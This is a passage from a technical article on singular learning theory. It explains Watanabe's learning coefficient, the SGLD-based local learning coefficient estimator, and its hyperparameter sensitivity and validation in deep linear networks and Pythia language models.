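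F ≈ nL_n(θ̂) + (d/2)·log n,

where θ̂ is the best fit to the training data. This is the Bayesian information criterion that Schwarz published in 1978. Each parameter adds ½ log n, whatever it does.

At a degenerate minimum the region is wider. If the loss rises with the fourth power of the distance in some direction, the width there is of order n^(−1/4) and the direction adds only ¼ log n. A direction in which the loss doesn't change adds nothing. Watanabe's general formula is

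F = nL_n(θ₀) + λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n + a remainder that doesn't grow with n.

Here θ₀ minimises the true loss, which is the average loss over all the data the source could produce, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. The same λ determines how well Bayesian predictions work on new data. Furman and Lau (2024) recount in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that the expected loss of these predictions exceeds the best possible loss by about λ/n.

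The formula implies that Bayesian learning sometimes favours a worse fit. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than another but a λ lower by 5. Its higher loss adds 0.01n to its free energy and its lower λ subtracts 5 log n, so Bayesian learning favours it until there are about 4,200 examples and favours the other solution after that. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, explains that when two solutions fit equally well, the more degenerate one is increasingly favoured as n grows. These theorems are about Bayesian learning, not gradient descent. Ordinary training also goes through sudden changes, but *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) describes their connection to the Bayesian ones as a conjecture.

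### Calculating the exponent

With the multiplicity included, the volume law for parameters within a tolerance ε of the minimum becomes

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1) as ε goes to zero.

For the loss w², the parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = ½. For w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = ¼.

A change of coordinates confirms that λ = ½ for the two-weight network f = uv. With p = uv and q = u, the excess loss is proportional to (p − 1)² and doesn't depend on q, so only the width in p shrinks. The change of coordinates rescales areas by a factor that stays between two positive constants near (1, 1), so it can change c but not the exponent.

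Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Hessian-based measures of flatness lack this property. The two-weight network computes the same function at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), and λ is ½ at both, but the largest curvature is 2 at the first point and about 100 at the second.

The loss u²v² near zero shows where the logarithm comes from. Its minima form a cross, because the loss is zero whenever u = 0 or v = 0. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area with a loss below ε is

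4√ε + 2√ε·(−log ε).

The second term dominates for small ε, so λ = ½ and m = 2. At a point on only one arm of the cross, such as (0.5, 0), λ is still ½ but m is 1.

For more complicated losses, finding λ relies on resolution of singularities, a theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. It guarantees coordinates in which the excess loss is locally a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁)·u₂^(2k₂)·…, and volume is multiplied by |u₁^h₁·u₂^h₂·…|. Each coordinate that affects the loss gives a fraction (h + 1)/(2k). The smallest fraction is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that share it. For u²v², both fractions are ½. For the bowl u² + v², substituting v = us turns the loss into u²(1 + s²) and multiplies area by |u|, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, half the parameter count. Watanabe works through a neural network with three parameters, for which λ is ¾ instead of the 1½ of a regular model.

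Nobody can do this calculation for a realistic network. The main exception is the deep linear network, for which Miki Aoyagi derived a formula in 2024.

λ measures complexity only relative to the way a model uses its parameters. Partly in reply to the critic Joar Skalse, Lau and colleagues constructed a model with one weight that mixes two functions, w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂. Let f₁ be the identity and f₂ a random lookup table. The model computes the identity at w = 1, where λ = ½, and the lookup table at w = 0, where λ = 1/16. By this measure the lookup table is the simpler solution. Lau and colleagues find the example contrived and suspect that λ is less arbitrary in neural networks, but they have no proof.

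### Watanabe's theorem

Even where a formula for λ exists, it depends on the unknown source of the data. Watanabe's 2012 paper therefore gives a way to estimate λ from a training set. It uses the tempered posterior, a distribution over parameters with density proportional to

φ(θ)·exp(−nβL_n(θ)).

The number β is the inverse temperature. β = 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior, and smaller values spread the distribution out.

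The idea is easiest to see if we pretend that we know the true loss. When m = 1, the volume law implies that the amount of parameter space with an excess loss near t is proportional to t^(λ−1). The tempered posterior gives these parameters the weight exp(−nβt). Averaging nβt over the distribution then gives

∫ t^λ·e^(−t) dt ÷ ∫ t^(λ−1)·e^(−t) dt = λ,

with both integrals running from zero to infinity. So the average excess loss, multiplied by nβ, equals λ. For the loss w², the distribution is a bell curve on which nβw² averages ½.

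In practice we know only the training loss, which differs from the true loss by chance. At β = 1, these differences are about as large as the excess loss we want to average. The ratio of the differences to the excess loss shrinks in proportion to √β, so β has to go to zero as the dataset grows. But nβ has to go to infinity, or the samples won't concentrate where the volume law holds.

Watanabe chose β = β₀/log n, where β₀ is a constant, and proved that the average training loss over the tempered posterior satisfies

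n × average loss = nL_n(θ₀) + λ·(log n)/β₀ + U·√(λ·(log n)/(2β₀)) + a bounded remainder,

where U is a random number with mean zero. Subtracting nL_n(θ₀) and multiplying by β leaves λ plus an error that goes to zero.

With β₀ = 1, the average also matches the free energy to leading order, which was Watanabe's reason for using 1/log n. *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2015) shows numerically that the temperature giving an exact match approaches 1/log n as the dataset grows. Other choices of β also work for estimating λ alone. Elliott and colleagues proved a version of the theorem for reinforcement learning that requires only that β go to zero while nβ goes to infinity.

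The error shrinks slowly as the number of examples, n, grows. If the model can reproduce the source of the data, the variance of the estimate is at most about λ/(2 log n) for β₀ = 1. Halving that bound requires squaring n, for instance from a million to a trillion.

The theorem depends on the assumptions listed in the first section, including an analytic log-likelihood ratio and relatively finite variance. Watanabe notes that the variance condition generally fails for a singular model that can't reproduce the source exactly. A network trained on real photographs or text is singular and probably can't reproduce its source. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear whether the condition is reasonable for real data. Networks with ReLU units also break the analyticity condition, because a ReLU has a kink at zero. A network that violates these conditions loses the guarantee, but its estimate may still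 be right, because the conditions are sufficient but not always necessary.

Watanabe tried the method on linear networks with six inputs, six outputs and one hidden layer. The true relationship had rank 3, so three hidden units were enough to represent it. The estimates are averages over 100 datasets of 500 examples each.

| Hidden units | Parameters | Half the parameters | Exact λ | Estimated λ |
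|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 24 | 12 | 10 | 9.93 |
| 3 | 36 | 18 | 13.5 | 13.44 |
| 4 | 48 | 24 | 15 | 14.69 |
| 5 | 60 | 30 | 16 | 15.74 |
| 6 | 72 | 36 | 17 | 16.53 |

With three hidden units, inserting an invertible 3×3 matrix and its inverse between the layers leaves the function unchanged. That gives nine free directions, which each lower λ by ½ and together reduce it from 18 to 13.5. Going from three units to six doubles the number of parameters but raises λ by only 3.5, because the task doesn't need the extra units.

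In this experiment, Watanabe used the Metropolis method, which accepts or rejects each proposed move by a rule that makes the samples follow the right distribution in the long run. He also compared the average losses at two temperatures, so the unknown L_n(θ₀) cancelled out and he did not have to estimate it.

### The estimator for large networks

Lau and colleagues wanted to estimate λ at θ*, the solution that training had reached, for networks with millions of parameters. Traditional samplers take too much computation because they go through the whole dataset at every step.

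1. Temper the posterior with β = 1/log n. For a million examples, β is about 0.072 and nβ is about 72,000.
2. Hold the parameters near θ* by adding a Gaussian term. The density becomes proportional to exp(−nβL_n(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²), where γ sets the strength of the pull.
3. Start at θ* and draw samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step changes the parameters by (α/2)·(−nβ·g + γ(θ* − θ)) plus random noise. Here g is the gradient of the loss on a minibatch, a small random part of the data, and the noise has variance α for each parameter.
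4. Discard the early steps and average the loss over the rest.
5. Subtract the loss at θ* and multiply by nβ:

λ̂ = nβ·(average loss − L_n(θ*)).

The estimate is low if the loss hardly rises when noise moves the parameters around.

If the loss is quadratic and the sampler works perfectly, we can calculate the result exactly. A direction with curvature h contributes

½ × h ÷ (h + γ/(nβ)).

In each direction, damping shrinks an influence estimate by this same fraction, with the damping strength in place of γ/(nβ). With a million examples and γ = 1, γ/(nβ) is about 0.000014. Directions with much more curvature than this each add about ½ to the estimated coefficient, and directions with much less add almost nothing. As with influence functions, the user has to choose a setting, here γ, that determines which directions count as flat.

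### Where practice departs from the theorem

The similarity to damping is limited. Unlike the influence formula, Watanabe's theory doesn't need an invertible Hessian, so λ is defined at degenerate minima too. But in deep networks the estimator is not guaranteed to recover λ, because the procedure departs from the theorem in several ways.

The definition requires θ* to be a local minimum of the true loss, but researchers usually want to follow λ̂ during training, when the network is still improving. Lau and colleagues estimated it every 1,000 steps in some of their ResNet18 experiments. At such a checkpoint, the sampler can drift to lower loss until the average is below L_n(θ*), which makes λ̂ negative even though a volume exponent cannot be. Lau and colleagues removed these cases by hand, along with runs that diverged, and report that both were rare.

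Training can at best bring a network to a minimum of the training loss, not of the true loss. For singular models, Watanabe advised against using the loss of the fitted parameters in place of L_n(θ₀). The gap between the two, multiplied by n, doesn't shrink with more data, and he expected it to be much larger than in regular models. Lau and colleagues make this substitution, and the final multiplication by β shrinks the resulting error only as 1/log n. They saw no harm from it in deep linear networks.

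**The neighbourhood.** The theorem averages over a bounded region where no parameters have a lower loss than θ*, but the estimator uses a Gaussian term, which has no boundary. Lau and colleagues show that an expansion like Watanabe's still holds with some coefficient, but they only conjecture that this coefficient equals λ at θ*. The two can't be equal in general if γ stays fixed while n grows, because the advantage of a better minimum elsewhere grows in proportion to nβ while the penalty for moving there stays the same. Elliott and colleagues note that for any particular nβ, a narrow enough Gaussian keeps nearly all the samples in the neighbourhood. However, Lau and colleagues warn that if the Gaussian's pull towards θ* is very strong, it can overwhelm the gradient of the loss, and the samples then no longer reflect the shape of the loss.

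**Minibatches.** Computing each gradient on a minibatch adds noise that the target distribution doesn't account for, so sampling is no longer formally guaranteed to be unbiased, as Furman and Lau acknowledge. The estimator also reuses the minibatch losses for its average. Their noise is unbiased, so averaging over many steps reduces it. An error in the loss at θ* doesn't average out, because the estimator subtracts the same value from every sample. With nβ at 72,000, an error of 0.001 in that loss shifts λ̂ by 72. Lau and colleagues' published algorithm computes this loss on the whole dataset, whereas Hitchcock and Hoogland used a single minibatch in their benchmark.

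The estimator depends on n and the inverse temperature β only through their product, and researchers often treat nβ as a setting to adjust. A smaller nβ shrinks the gradient term, so the sampler stays stable with larger steps. The theorem by Elliott and colleagues allows many temperature schedules, but it is a result about a limit, so it can't guarantee that a particular value works for a particular dataset.

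The choice matters because 1/(nβ) sets the scale of loss at which the estimator measures λ. For the loss w⁴ + 0.0001·w², λ is 0.5 by definition, because the quadratic term dominates close enough to zero. But it dominates only where the loss is below about 0.00000002. At nβ = 72,000 the samples reach much higher losses, so even a perfect sampler would give 0.25, the value for w⁴ alone.

This difference may be useful. If all the curvatures at a minimum are tiny but positive, λ is d/2, the same as at any other regular minimum. The estimate at a finite temperature can still show that the loss is nearly flat in many directions, but it then depends on nβ and estimates something other than the λ in the theorem.

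### A sampler without a guarantee

SGLD imitates a continuous process in which the parameters slide down the gradient while random noise pushes them around. Under mild conditions, the desired distribution is the only one that this process leaves unchanged. A computer has to take finite steps, which introduces an error even when the loss is quadratic and the gradients are exact. A direction with curvature h should contribute ½ (ignoring the Gaussian term), but with steps of size α it contributes

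½ ÷ (1 − αnβh/4).

If αnβh is 1, the contribution is ⅔. As αnβh approaches 4, the contribution grows without limit, and beyond 4 the sampler diverges. Elliott and colleagues list the size of this bias as an open problem for singular models.

Shrinking the steps over time removes the bias in theory, but the proofs assume limits on how fast the gradient grows. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks violate these assumptions. The output of such a network with M layers is a product of M weight matrices applied to the input, so it is a polynomial of degree M in the weights. The squared loss therefore has degree 2M, and its gradient has degree 2M − 1. The convergence proofs they survey generally require a gradient that grows no faster than linearly with distance, or a similar condition. Only networks with M = 1 meet this requirement. These are also the only ones without degenerate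 minima, so the proofs exclude the linear networks that need singular learning theory.

They also cite a 2011 proof by Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden that the exact-gradient version of the sampler diverges if the gradient grows faster than linearly.

The two-weight network has two layers, so its loss has degree 4. When u and v both equal r, the gradient in each weight is r³ − r. Suppose the step size makes αnβ/2 = 0.1, and the noise and the Gaussian term are left out. Starting from 1.1, r moves to about 1.08 and then settles towards 1. Starting from 5, it moves to −7, then to about 27, then to about −1,850. The Gaussian term can't prevent this, because its pull grows only linearly in r.

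The sampler can reach such unstable regions by moving along the degenerate minima. The loss is constant along the curve uv = 1, so it doesn't stop the noise from moving the weights along the curve. The curvature across the curve is u² + v², which rises from 2 at (1, 1) to about 20 at (4.5, 0.22), where αnβh exceeds 4 and the steps start to overshoot. With nβ at 72,000, a run of 50,000 steps would almost certainly stay stable because the noise would move the weights only about 0.4 along the curve, but an endless run would eventually reach the unstable region.

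The missing guarantee doesn't mean the estimates are wrong, because the negative results concern the whole parameter space, whereas researchers take short runs near θ*. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that several samplers recover the known λ of deep linear networks well at suitable step sizes, and they call explaining this an open problem. A proof for bounded parameter spaces might be possible, but it wouldn't apply to these experiments, which impose no boundary.

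*Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime* (Oberweis and Cayci, 2025) proves convergence for a continuous-time version of SGLD, but the result doesn't fill the gap. It covers lazy training, in which the parameters move so little that the network behaves like its linearised version, and it requires regularity conditions on the Hessian. It shows that the process approaches the minimum of the training loss, but estimating λ requires samples spread around that minimum in the right proportions.

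Hitchcock and Hoogland think that an explanation will have to account for what determines the region a sampler explores in practice. The length of the run seems to be part of the answer. For their largest deep linear networks, which had about 100 million parameters, Lau and colleagues ran the sampler for 50,000 steps with α = 0.00000002 and γ = 1. With these settings, the noise moves a parameter by about 0.03 in a flat direction over the whole run, while the Gaussian term would allow a spread of about 1. The length of the run therefore limited how far the sampler went in the flat directions, and γ had almost no effect there.

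## How learning-coefficient estimates are tuned and tested

No theorem guarantees that the sampler behind the LLC estimate works in a deep network, and its output depends on settings that the theory does not specify. Researchers therefore choose the settings by looking at the estimates, then compare the results with something else they know about the network. How strict this comparison must be depends on whether they need the estimate to be a correct exponent, to rank solutions correctly even if its size is wrong, or only to show when something changes during training.

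### Choosing the settings

The most important settings are the step size α, the product nβ and the strength γ of the pull towards the trained parameters. Researchers usually try a grid of values with short runs and plot the loss at every step. In a good run, the loss rises from the trained network's loss and levels off. If the loss keeps climbing, the sampler hasn't settled. Spikes or numerical errors mean the steps are too large. If the loss falls below its starting value, the sampler has reached better parameters than the trained ones.

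Among the runs that pass, researchers look for a plateau, a range of settings over which the estimate hardly changes. They pick settings from this range and use them for every checkpoint.

The settings researchers choose can be far from the theory's values. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used nβ = 30, whereas Watanabe's temperature gives about 72,000 for a million examples. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) set the step sizes by hand in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) kept nβ at 30 and γ at 300 for the Pythia language models, but lowered the step size from 0.001 for the model with 14 million parameters to 0.000003 for the one with 6.9 billion.

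### Why a plateau can mislead

The true coefficient doesn't depend on any of these settings, so a plateau looks like a sign that the estimate has reached it. The quadratic case shows why that can be wrong. If the loss is quadratic and the sampler works perfectly, the estimate is

½ Σ τr²μ ÷ (1 + τr²μ),

where the sum runs over the curvatures μ. This is the fraction from the previous section in the notation of Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. Here τ stands for nβ, and r = 1/√γ is how far the Gaussian term alone would let each parameter spread. The settings enter only through τr², which equals nβ/γ.

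For example, a minimum with three parameters and curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.0001 has a true coefficient of 3/2, because all three curvatures are positive. The table shows what each direction contributes and what the estimate would be, with rounded values.

| τr² | Curvature 100 | Curvature 1 | Curvature 0.0001 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
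| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

The estimate rises only from 0.95 to 1.04 between τr² = 10 and τr² = 1,000. Anyone who swept this range would see a plateau and wrongly report 1. If the third curvature were exactly zero, the estimate would look almost the same over this range, but 1 would be correct. A sweep therefore can't distinguish a flat direction from one whose curvature is too small to detect at the settings used.

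This example has a plateau because its curvatures have a wide gap between 1 and 0.0001. Real networks may not have such a gap. Ji and colleagues measured the curvatures of each attention head and each MLP (the other main type of block in a transformer) in the Pythia model with one billion parameters. They found no plateau. The formula's value for a typical block grew about fourfold with each tenfold increase in τr² until τr² reached a million, and faster after that.

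For the Pythia settings of Urdshals and colleagues, τr² is 30/300 = 0.1, so a direction needs a curvature of 10 to make half its full contribution. When every curvature is far below 10, the formula reduces to a constant times the sum of the curvatures and no longer counts directions. Their sampler differed from the ideal one the formula assumes, because it rescaled its steps and ran for only 100 or 200 of them, but the formula gives no reason to expect these settings to yield a learning coefficient.

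*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) gives a theoretical interpretation of the temperature. It breaks the patterns in sequence data into components of different strengths, called modes, and shows that the LLC estimate is insensitive to modes below a threshold that depends partly on the temperature. The estimate then describes the loss landscape for a simplified version of the data that lacks the weak patterns. On this account, lowering nβ makes the estimate insensitive to more of the weaker patterns.

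This makes an estimate at nβ = 30 easier to defend, but it also means that estimates at different temperatures measure different quantities, just as each damping strength defines a different PBRF. Urdshals and colleagues say the effect is not yet fully understood, so they compare only checkpoints of the same model, measured with the same settings.

### Networks whose coefficient is known

Deep linear networks are the best test of the estimate's absolute value because a formula gives the true coefficient. Lau and colleagues had compared their estimates with the lowest coefficient of any optimal solution of the network, which may be lower than that of the solution they sampled. Hitchcock and Hoogland instead generated solutions whose exact coefficients they could calculate. They used the most degenerate solutions possible in networks with up to about 100 million parameters, and typical solutions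 in networks with up to about 10,000 parameters, because calculating the coefficients of typical solutions takes too long in larger networks.

The most degenerate solutions are a demanding test because the Hessian doesn't determine their learning coefficients, so an estimator must measure more than curvature to get them right. For example, if the two-weight network's target is 0, its loss is ½u²v². Every second derivative is zero at u = v = 0, so the quadratic formula gives 0 for every setting. The true coefficient is ½, as for any multiple of u²v².

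Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers, each running for 50,000 steps with Watanabe's temperature. Every sampler gave the right answer on average at some step size. But with plain SGLD, many runs diverged at the step sizes where the average error was close to zero. Two versions of SGLD that adapt the step size to each parameter were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between runs.

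One variant of SGLD uses RMSProp preconditioning, which divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients and scales the noise to match. If two directions have curvatures of 10,000 and 1, plain SGLD has to keep its steps small enough for the steep direction, and then takes on the order of 10,000 steps to settle in the other. If the sampler stops before that, the gentler direction contributes too little and the estimate is too low. Preconditioning takes smaller steps for parameters with large gradients and larger steps for the rest, so the two directions settle at more similar speeds. It adjusts each parameter separately, so it helps less when the steep directions are mixtures of many parameters.

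They also checked how often the estimates ranked two solutions correctly. The two adaptive samplers did this better than the others over a wider range of step sizes, and they ranked solutions well even at step sizes too small to give accurate values.

A more practical advantage of RMSProp is that it fails visibly when the steps are too large, either giving absurdly high estimates or breaking down. The other adaptive sampler, modelled on the Adam optimiser, gets worse gradually. On a small language model, plain SGLD sometimes gave plausible but inaccurate estimates.

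The benchmark leaves some doubt about the absolute values of the estimates, even in linear networks. Both adaptive samplers gave estimates that were too high on typical solutions. Plain SGLD was accurate on those but gave estimates that were too low on the most degenerate solutions. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for these errors. Because the bias depends on how degenerate a solution is, it could distort comparisons between solutions that differ in degeneracy. They also chose the step sizes for this comparison by accuracy, which isn't possible for a language model because its true learning coefficient is unknown.

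Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy. Their learning coefficient always equals half the number of independent constraints on the parameters near the solution, but in general this value is only an upper limit. For example, the loss w⁴ puts one constraint on w, but its coefficient is ¼ rather than ½.

Formulas for non-linear networks would widen the test. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derive one for networks with a single hidden layer whose units square their input. With d inputs, p outputs and K hidden units, the coefficient at a typical solution is

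λ = K(d + p − 1)/2,

up to a maximum that depends on d and p. Each hidden unit has d + p weights. Multiplying its incoming weights by a number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c² leaves the output unchanged, so each unit loses one direction. A network with 14 inputs, 7 outputs and 10 hidden units has 210 weights and a coefficient of 100, compared with 105 for a regular model of that size. The formula assumes that no unit is idle and that the units aren't related in some special way, and trained networks may violate both conditions.

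### Compressing the Pythia models

Nobody knows the true coefficient of a transformer, so Urdshals and colleagues compared the estimate with a different measure of complexity. If a solution has a low λ, rounding its parameters should raise the loss only slightly. They rounded every weight to one of a fixed number of evenly spaced values and looked for the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. They did this for Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000.

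Within each model, checkpoints with a higher estimated LLC needed more values. The relationship was nearly linear over a large part of training, with an R² of at least 0.98, but Urdshals and colleagues left some checkpoints out of these fits, so that figure describes only the stretches where a line fitted well. Other kinds of compression matched the LLC less closely. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, the tolerable amount of compression mostly followed the LLC, but the relationship flattened late in training for the largest model. When they removed attention heads, the results were too irregular to compare.

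The main weakness is that both quantities rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the number of values against the training step gives much the same curve as plotting it against the LLC. Almost anything that grows steadily during training would therefore correlate with compressibility in this test. Comparing models that had trained for the same time but learned different solutions would be more informative.

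Their theory also predicts how many bits each weight needs. By an informal argument, a grid cell must have no more volume than the region where the loss rises by less than ε, which gives about

(λ/d)·log₂(1/ε) bits per weight

for a model with d weights. The estimated coefficients were in the hundreds. With ε = 0.5, the formula gives the largest model less than a millionth of a bit per weight, whereas even the coarsest grid needs one bit. The formula holds only for small ε and leaves out constants, so this failure doesn't refute the theory. But it does mean that the experiment supports only a correlation, and not the size of either number.

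Urdshals and colleagues report that they could not use 1/log n, the only temperature with a theoretical justification, because it did not give stable estimates. They also call the estimated values unrealistic for models of this size. Their results support ranking the checkpoints of one model. Comparisons between models of different sizes are less reliable, because the step size changed with the model.

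### How far the samples travel

One reason the values were unrealistic may be that the sampled networks were much worse than the trained one. The estimate is nβ times the average rise in loss, so with nβ = 30, an estimate of 100 means that the sampled networks had an average loss about 3.3 higher than the trained network. For a language model, that means giving the correct next token about 28 times less probability (on a geometric average). Averaging over such networks gives little information about the immediate surroundings of the trained parameters.

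Ji and colleagues measured how far the sampler moves in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. Their test data were strings of nested brackets, in which the model must predict the right closing bracket. They ran plain SGLD for 160 steps on the whole model and on five of its components, at four checkpoints, using the settings of a standard software library.

The sampler moved the weights by about three times their typical size with a step size of 0.00001, and by about seven times with 0.0001. No run ended in the region where the model's predictions stay nearly the same, defined as an average change of at most 0.02 in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The typical change was between 1.6 and 3.5. Random noise caused nearly all of the movement, because the gradient's part of each step was only a few thousandths as large as the noise.

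With the smaller step size, the estimate was negative in at least 21 of 24 cases, with a median of −172 at one temperature and −544 at another. This is partly because Pythia had trained on ordinary text, so its parameters weren't at a minimum of the loss on these brackets, and even a weak gradient was enough to lower that loss.

A stronger pull towards the trained parameters doesn't solve the problem. Keeping the weights within a twentieth of their typical size would require a γ of about 700,000, instead of the library's 100. At that strength, the pull overwhelms the gradient, as Lau and colleagues warned, and the samples carry almost no information about the loss.

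These runs used plain SGLD, so they don't show how far the preconditioned sampler of Urdshals and colleagues moved, but the calculation from their estimates suggests that it also moved far.

### Following the estimate through training

Many researchers care more about how the LLC changes than about its value. In a toy model, Chen, Lau and colleagues saw the loss fall and the LLC rise as the network moved from one solution to another. This happened both in Bayesian learning as the amount of data increased and in ordinary training as the number of steps increased. Later studies matched changes in the LLC to known stages in the training of small transformers.

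Cullen and colleagues applied the same idea to grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it gives correct answers on new data. They trained small networks to add numbers modulo a prime. They argue that the network first memorises the examples in a solution with a high λ, then moves to a general solution with a lower one. In their experiments, the estimated LLC followed the onset of generalisation. They don't claim the theory can predict when gradient descent will reach the second solution.

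A changing LLC is only useful if it adds something to the loss, which anyone can plot without a sampler. Ji and colleagues found a case where it added little. They estimated the LLC of the whole Pythia model at all 154 of its published checkpoints, using a very low nβ of 1.77. At the last checkpoint the samples had an average loss of 10.56, close to the 10.83 of a model that guesses at random among all 50,304 tokens. When the sampler wrecks the model equally badly at every checkpoint, the estimate is roughly

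nβ × (a constant − the trained model's loss),

and its curve is the training loss turned upside down. Across the checkpoints, the estimate had a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of the loss. The match was much looser after step 2,000, and other researchers use a higher nβ. Still, anyone who claims that the LLC marks a stage should first check that the loss doesn't mark it equally well.

SGLD estimates for individual heads and MLPs contained information beyond the loss. During training, Pythia gradually learned to track how far back the last unclosed bracket was, as measured by a linear readout of its activations. The estimates rose along with this ability, and the median rank correlation was still 0.46 after Ji and colleagues corrected for loss, weight size and training step. But when they compared only the changes from one checkpoint to the next, the correlation fell to 0.02. The estimates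 followed the ability's slow rise but not its improvements between checkpoints.

### Using the samples to predict the effect of data

The samples can also predict what a training example does, and retraining can check that prediction. Bayesian influence functions start from the tempered posterior and give each training example its own weight, normally 1. Let φ be a quantity of interest, such as the loss on a test input. Differentiating its average over the posterior with respect to the weight of example i gives −β·Cov(φ, ℓᵢ), where ℓᵢ is the loss on that example and the covariance is taken over the sampled parameters. Removing the example lowers its weight from 1 to 0, so the predicted change is

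β·Cov(φ, ℓᵢ).

If the sampled networks that have high loss on a training example also tend to have high loss on the test input, removing the example from training should raise the test loss.

This needs no inverse Hessian, but it is closely related to the classical formula. When the loss is quadratic and φ and ℓᵢ are nearly linear over the samples, the covariance works out as

(1/n)·∇φᵀ(H + (γ/nβ)·I)⁻¹∇ℓᵢ,

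which is a damped influence function with damping γ/nβ. The choice of damping has therefore become a choice of sampler settings. With γ = 300 and nβ = 30 the damping would be 10. When the loss isn't quadratic, the covariance also picks up effects that the classical formula misses.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method predicts the results of retraining about as well as the leading alternatives. This is evidence that samples near a trained network carry information about it. It doesn't validate the LLC, because ranking training examples well requires only that the covariances have the right relative sizes. The samples could meet this requirement and still give an exponent that is wrong by a large factor.

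*Patterning* (George Wang and Murfet, 2026) uses the same kind of covariance to predict how a shift in the training data would change measurements of a model's internal parts. Wang and Murfet work backwards, choosing the change they want in those measurements and solving for the data that should produce it. They report that re-weighting the data this way could speed up or delay the formation of an induction circuit, which lets a language model continue a sequence it has seen before.

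This test is more demanding than matching a curve to stages after training, because the researchers predict an effect and then try to cause it. The result would mean more if it were compared with a simple alternative, such as adding text with many repeated sequences. Someone who knew what an induction circuit does could probably speed up its development this way, without any sampling.

### What is left after subtracting curvature

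Ji and colleagues also tested whether the geometry of the loss identifies the parts of a model that perform a particular task. They first identified, without using geometry, the parts of Pythia that handle brackets. By switching components off and restoring them, they found 26 of the 144 heads and MLPs that together account for most of the model's bracket handling. To confirm this, they removed the information about open brackets from the components that write it. Accuracy fell from 61.4 to 14.8 percent, while removing random information of the same size barely changed it.

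They then measured the loss around each component at every checkpoint and avoided two of the problems described above. They replaced the ordinary loss with the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, so the checkpoint was an exact minimum by construction. They also drew random changes to one component at a time and kept only those that left the predictions nearly unchanged, rather than using a sampler that could wander.

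For each component, they compared three quantities with its causal effect, which is how much the predictions change when the component's output is set to zero. The Fisher trace is half the sum of the curvatures. The count is the value of the quadratic formula at τr² = 1,000,000, which is approximately the number of constrained directions. The gain curvature measures how sharply the predictions change when the component's output is scaled slightly up or down. The table gives median partial rank correlations between changes in each quantity and changes in the causal effect from one checkpoint to the next, controlling for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The last column replaces each component's causal effect with the median effect across all components.

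| Quantity | Own causal effect | Median effect of all components |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Gain curvature | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The paper's main result is a correlation of 0.51, but it provides very little information about individual components, because a component's Fisher trace correlates almost as well with the whole model's average as with the component's own effect. As Ji and colleagues say, most of the agreement comes from a trend that the components share.

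The count is more specific to each component, but its correlation is only 0.09 for components inside the bracket circuit, where it would be most useful, compared with 0.47 for those outside. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important by having a stronger effect along directions that the data already constrain, which doesn't change the count. The exponent λ has the same limitation even when estimated perfectly, since it is ½ for both w² and 100w².

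The gain curvature does best, but it is measured by scaling a component's output by a fraction of a percent, and setting that output to zero is a larger version of the same intervention. The gain curvature also doesn't require singular learning theory.

Subtracting the quadratic part of an LLC estimate should leave whatever the LLC adds to ordinary curvature. Within the region of unchanged predictions, this remainder was tiny, typically 0.03 percent of the estimate at τr² = 10,000. It grew when the draws reached further from the trained weights, but its changes over training didn't follow the components' causal effects. Estimates from the SGLD runs that left the region correlated with this remainder at 0.50, so the standard estimates don't measure only curvature. The additional signal was again mostly a trend across the whole model.

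Interactions between components were a partial exception. For pairs in the circuit, a measure of how one component alters the response to the other had a correlation of about 0.15 with the effect of switching both off, after correction for curvature. For other pairs, the correlation was 0.05.

These results come from one model and one artificial task. They don't contradict the results for deep linear networks, where an estimator has to detect more than curvature to be correct. The degeneracy in Pythia may be of a different kind, or these measurements may have been too coarse to show it.

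At the last checkpoint, a carefully sampled estimate ranked the components much as their causal effects did, with a correlation of 0.64. The Fisher trace gave nearly the same ranking as the estimate. For brackets in natural text, the estimate's correlation with causal effects was only 0.16. When Ji and colleagues repeated the sampling with random changes of the same absolute size for every weight, instead of changes in proportion to typical weight size, the correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56. These rankings depend on the units of the weights, although the true λ does not, so a researcher ranking components also has to choose the units.

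## Linearised networks and where real training departs from them

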